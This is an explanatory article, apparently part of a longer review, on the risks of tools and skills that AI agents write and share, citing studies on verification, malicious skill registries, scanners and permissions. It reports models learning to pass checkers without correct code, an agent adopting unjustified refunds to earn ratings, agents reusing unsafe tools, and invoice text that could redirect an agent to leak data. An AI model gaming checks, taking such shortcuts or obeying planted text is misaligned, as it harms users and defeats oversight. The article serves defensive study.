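But a proof only shows that the code meets its specification, which may be incomplete or wrong. If the specification only requires a sorting function to return a list in order, a function that always returns an empty list passes. The specification must also require the output to contain the same words as the input. Even then, it can contain the same mistake as the code, such as putting capital letters first or mishandling free periods that cross midnight.

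A model that writes both the program and the proof may also find a way around the check. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) notes that a model trained to pass a checker can learn to pass it without writing a correct program. The researchers therefore also inspect the submitted program, and they go by their inspection when it disagrees with the checker. A simple precaution is to keep the specification in a file that the tool maker cannot change.

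Checking a tool still requires knowing what it is for. In small experiments, *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) compared mistakes that a reader can infer from code with mistakes that only a specialist would recognise. One function divided an insurance premium by 365 days when the industry's convention was to use the actual number of days. AI reviewers found between none and all of the planted mistakes, depending on how easily they could guess the right rule from the code. Skill at reading Python does not tell a reviewer which convention an insurer uses, so the most useful reviewer of such a tool may be an insurance clerk, even one who cannot program.

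## What risks come with tools that many models share?

When Cai and colleagues introduced LATM in 2023, they warned that models making their own tools could produce solutions that are "suboptimal, incorrect, or even potentially harmful". They also thought people might lose control of such systems if they spread without regulation, and said their study did not address these problems in depth. The tools in their study did tasks like sorting words and comparing calendars, so a faulty one could do little damage.

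People now widely share tools and skills that run inside agents able to open files, send mail and use passwords. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) counted 65,175 skills on ClawHub, a public registry for the open-source agent OpenClaw. The most popular 1% averaged about 20,000 downloads each, so a fault in one of them could reach thousands of users.

### Agents that make unsafe tools by accident

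A tool can be dangerous even if nobody meant any harm. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) gave agents 25 pairs of tasks. The first task was harmless, such as unpacking an archive into a folder, and the agent could write and keep a tool for it. The second was similar but had a security risk, such as an archive that could overwrite files outside the folder. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged whether the agent had handled the second task safely.

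Agents running on eight models acted unsafely in an average of 65.5% of the second tasks. The rates ranged from 56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was also the judge, to 76% for GPT-4o. With only 25 pairs of tasks, the gap between them is five tasks, so the ranking means little. The average is more informative, although the models date from 2024 and 2025. The main results also do not compare these agents with ones that wrote new code for the second task, so they do not show how much of the danger came from reuse.

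The tool itself was vulnerable in 34.5% of the tasks. In another 31.0%, the tool was sound but the agent used it without a check that the new situation required. Testing the tool alone would miss this second problem, which accounts for nearly half of the unsafe results. In a separate example, an agent wrote a tool that removed names, phone numbers and similar details from customer records. The agent later used the tool on medical records and left in ages and postcodes, which can be enough to identify a patient.

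Shao and colleagues also tested whether agents recognise harmful tools from outside sources. They made 371 samples by hiding malicious code in copies of eight popular software projects, then asked six models to turn each sample into a tool. Qwen3-235B did best, refusing 7.28% of the samples, while GPT-4o refused only one.

When the researchers told the models to assess a project's safety first, Qwen3-235B refused 69.0% of the malicious samples and Gemini 2.5 Flash refused 68.5%, up from 2.7%. Nearly a third still got through. The warning may have led the models to look for hidden code and find much of it, or it may have made them refuse more projects of every kind. A test on harmless projects would distinguish these explanations.

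### Unsafe habits from successful runs

Many systems, such as AgentDistill, build tools and skills from an agent's successful runs. But an agent can succeed because it skipped a safety check, and a filter that tests only the result will keep the shortcut.

Shao and colleagues saw an agent develop this kind of habit in a simulated customer service job. The agent kept a memory of past cases and behaved safely for about 50 rounds. Then it granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and began to treat refunds as the way to get good ratings. In another test, with seven models, the researchers wrote the case histories themselves. The models chose a harmful action in 71.8% of cases on average with these histories and in none without them. The researchers designed the histories to reward bad choices, so the figure shows how easily models pick up such habits, but not how often the habits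 arise in practice.

Ordinary work can also make a model less cautious. Qwen3-Coder-480B summarised strategies from three rounds of fixing software bugs. Adding these notes to its prompt cut its refusals of requests for harmful code from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share of requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Telling the model to treat the notes only as a reference raised refusals to 66.9%. The model's weights never changed, so text alone caused the drop, and text is easy to share. However, Shao and colleagues gave the notes back to the model that wrote them and did not test whether a published skill would affect other models the same way.

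*Learning by Doing* (2026) describes a stricter way of deciding when to trust a skill made from past runs. It ignores outcomes that only the agent reports, and sets the skill's trust value at the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for its success rate. For a skill that has succeeded in all of its n verified uses, the formula simplifies to about

n / (n + 3.84).

The trust value is therefore 21% after one use, 72% after ten and 93% after 50. The low early values guard against trusting a skill too soon, but a shortcut that always gets the right result would get the same trust value as a safe procedure. To catch such a shortcut, the verifier must also check what the agent did, such as whether it opened files it did not need.

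### How many public skills are dangerous?

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Skills in the Wild*, report vulnerabilities in 26.1% of the 31,132 community skills they analysed. They had collected 42,447 skills in December 2025, then removed duplicates, near-empty files and skills that were no longer available. Xu and Yan (2026) cite the 26.1% figure in *Agent Skills for Large Language Models*, a survey of early research on skills, but give the sample as 42,447.

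Liu, Wang and colleagues' scanner searched code and instructions for 14 suspicious patterns, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet then judged each match in context. The patterns fall into four groups: instructions that manipulate the agent, code that sends private data elsewhere, access beyond what the job requires, and reliance on outside code that someone could replace. On 200 skills that two researchers labelled by hand, 86.7% of the scanner's warnings were correct, and it found 82.5% of the vulnerable skills. Allowing for these errors, the team estimates that 23% to 30% of skills are vulnerable.

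The researchers use "vulnerability" very broadly, to cover deliberate malware, careless code, and practices that could cause harm without anyone intending it. A skill counts if it merely fails to specify which version of another software package it needs. Legitimate security-testing tools can also count, because they do many of the same things as an attacker's tools. Only 5.2% of the skills had a pattern they rated as high severity.

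Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, applied a much stricter standard to 98,380 skills from the same two registries a month later. They searched for suspicious patterns and found 4,287 candidates, then ran each one in an isolated environment with fake passwords. They examined the 762 that behaved suspiciously and confirmed 157 as malicious, or about one in 627 of all the skills.

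| What counts | Skills analysed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Any of 14 risky patterns, including careless code | 31,132 | 26.1% |
| A high-severity pattern | 31,132 | 5.2% |
| Harmful behaviour that researchers confirmed as deliberate | 98,380 | 0.16% |

The lowest figure is probably an underestimate. Liu, Chen and colleagues never ran the 94,093 skills that matched no pattern, and they stopped each run after 60 seconds, so they would have missed code that waits longer or needs a particular trigger. *MalSkills* (2026) reports 400 confirmed cases among roughly 150,000 skills, or about 0.3%.

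Such counts also depend on a few very active attackers. One was behind 54.1% of the 157 malicious skills, most of which imitated well-known brands. *MalSkillBench* (2026) likewise traces 703 malicious skills from ClawHub to a few large campaigns, which mostly used methods already known from other software. *Technical Report* (2026), by the security company Snyk, counts copies of a malicious skill separately when they appear under new names, so one attacker with a script can raise the rate considerably in a day.

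### Why scanners disagree

Since malicious skills are rare, even a good scanner will raise mostly false alarms. Suppose one skill in 600 is malicious, and a scanner catches 90% of those but also flags 5% of harmless skills. Among 100,000 skills, it will flag about 150 malicious ones and 5,000 harmless ones, so only about 3% of its warnings will be right. In Liu, Chen and colleagues' data, 3.7% of the candidates were malicious.

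In *Context Matters*, Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) collected 238,180 skills and found that different scanners flagged between 3.8% and 41.9% of the skills they checked. Of the 27,111 skills that five scanners all checked, 8,402 were flagged by at least one scanner, but only 33 were flagged by all five.

Scanners usually examine a skill without the project it belongs to. A skill that collects passwords looks alarming on its own but may make sense as part of a password manager. Holzbauer and colleagues compared 2,887 flagged cases with the code and documentation around them, and only 15 (0.52%) still looked suspicious. Two reviewers checked 18 of the flagged projects by hand and judged them all harmless. But an attacker can write convincing documentation, and the comparison left out ClawHub, where skills have no surrounding project.

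Scanners also miss a lot. Xiong and Zhang had two people decide which of 180 ClawHub skills deserved a closer look from a person, a broader category than malicious skills. The registry's three scanners caught between 22% and 61% of these. The reviewers flagged 24% of the skills that no scanner had warned about. *MalSkills* found 262 malicious skills in three registries that already had security checks. Trooskens and colleagues' scanner for generated programs had a similar weakness.

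### An invoice reader that can send mail

Permissions can limit the damage from a bad tool even when every scanner misses it. Suppose a strong model writes a skill that only needs to open a supplier's invoice and return the total. A small business installs it in an agent that also answers customers' emails. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) explains that a skill runs with the agent's access to files, networks and credentials. The invoice skill can therefore send email, even though nobody chose to allow it.

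That access could lead to a leak in several ways. A dishonest author could make the skill forward invoices. Even if the author is honest, an invoice could contain text addressed to the agent, and a weak model might obey that text. The model could also attach the wrong file when the skill has it send the total to the accounts department. If the agent cannot send anything while it handles the invoice, none of these leaks can happen, though the total may still be wrong.

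A sandbox, an isolated environment for running code, can stop the skill's script from using the network, but the agent reads the skill's instructions and the script's output outside the sandbox and still has a mail account. The limit must therefore apply to the agent too. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) proposes that each skill declare what it needs, and that the software running the agent block any tool call that requires something else. The business should also start a new session before it restores mail access, because text from the invoice may still be in the agent's context window.

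Some skills do need to send mail, such as one that reminds customers about unpaid invoices. The business could limit the recipients to known customers, or have the agent prepare drafts for a person to send. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* requires an explicit, recorded decision before any irreversible action. But people who see many such requests tend to approve them without much thought. Liu, Wang and colleagues use the term "consent gap" for the difference between what users approve and what a skill does.

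Xu and Yan propose giving each skill one of four levels of access, depending on how thoroughly people have checked it. The checks include scanning the code, asking a model whether the instructions match the stated purpose, and running the skill in a sandbox to compare its behaviour with the permissions it requests.

| Level | Access | What the invoice skill could do |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked | Instructions only, no tools | Nothing, because it cannot open the file |
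| Reviewed by the community | Tools that only read, no scripts | Have the model read the invoice itself |
| Approved by the organisation | Declared tools and chosen files, no network | Run its script on the invoice |
| Certified by a vendor | All tools, scripts and the network | Run its script and send mail |

Xu and Yan describe this as an untested proposal. The last row also gives the invoice skill more access than it needs. A vendor's approval is a reason to expect good work, but a certified skill can still contain a mistake, and the invoice skill doesn't need a mail account whether or not it is certified.

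### Signatures, fixed versions and recalls

A digital signature shows who published a skill and whether anyone has changed it since. It would help against attackers who imitate well-known brands if users or their software check the name. It does not show that the skill is safe, because an honest publisher can sign a faulty one. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) therefore puts skills with only a signature on the second-lowest of four trust levels. In *Skilldex* (2026), a system for distributing skills, official Anthropic skills carry a "verified" label, but the lack of a label never blocks installation.

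Version pinning means using only the reviewed version of a skill until someone reviews a newer one. Without it, a safe skill can change after approval. Holzbauer and colleagues found 121 skills whose listings pointed to seven abandoned GitHub addresses. Anyone could have taken over those addresses and replaced the skills, so the researchers reserved the account names. They recommend that registries keep their own unchangeable copies of skills.

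Pinning does not cover code that a script downloads each time it runs, so that code can change while the skill stays the same. Pinning also keeps known faults in use. Under the opposite rule, in *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts*, the software rejects an old version once it has encountered a newer one. This stops an attacker from bringing back a version with a known flaw, but it can force a business to use an update it has not tested. A compromise is to keep the reviewed version until the publisher or registry marks it as unsafe.

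A warning about a shared tool works only if it reaches the tool's users. The registries removed all 157 malicious skills that Liu, Chen and colleagues reported, which stopped new downloads. But installing a skill means copying a folder, and removing the listing does not delete the copies. Many skills also appear on several platforms, so a skill removed from one registry may still be available on another.

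Recalling a faulty skill is even harder when models revise skills. If one model merges the faulty skill with two others and a second model shortens the result, the fault may survive under a new name. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026), a survey of changing skill libraries, recommends logging every addition, revision, merger, split and deletion. A developer could use this log to trace which later skills came from the faulty one. But every system that changes the skill would have to keep the log, and a person who copies a few paragraphs by hand leaves no record.

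### Who answers for the harm?

Suppose one company's model wrote an invoice skill, another company published it, and a small business ran it on a third company's model, which then sent a customer's data to a stranger. The research on skills offers little help in deciding who is liable. *Dynamic Agent Skills* lists ownership, takedown and repair among the things a marketplace must handle, but assigning those jobs does not settle who pays for the damage.

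Users have to do much of the checking themselves. Liu, Wang and colleagues quote Anthropic's advice to install skills only from trusted sources and to "thoroughly audit untrusted skills". Few small businesses can do that. Specialised scanners miss many problems, and reading a finished tool is an unreliable way to find its faults. Users also get little help from each other. On ClawHub, 77.86% of skills have neither a star nor a comment. Although 99.82% name an owner whom users can contact, users can't tell from the name which model wrote the skill or whether anyone checked it.

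Blame should depend on what went wrong. If the script itself sent the data, whoever made or published it is at fault, but if the script was sound and the model attached the wrong file, the tool's maker may have done nothing wrong. Shao and colleagues' results suggest that both kinds of failure are common. A registry that kept offering the skill after a warning would also share the blame.

The business can tell these cases apart only if it has a record of the skill's exact version, its publisher, the model that ran it, the permissions it had and every call it made. In this example, only the business could have prevented the leak whatever the cause, by not giving an invoice reader access to mail. That is a good reason to make it responsible for permissions, but a weaker reason to make it responsible for flaws in code it couldn't realistically check.
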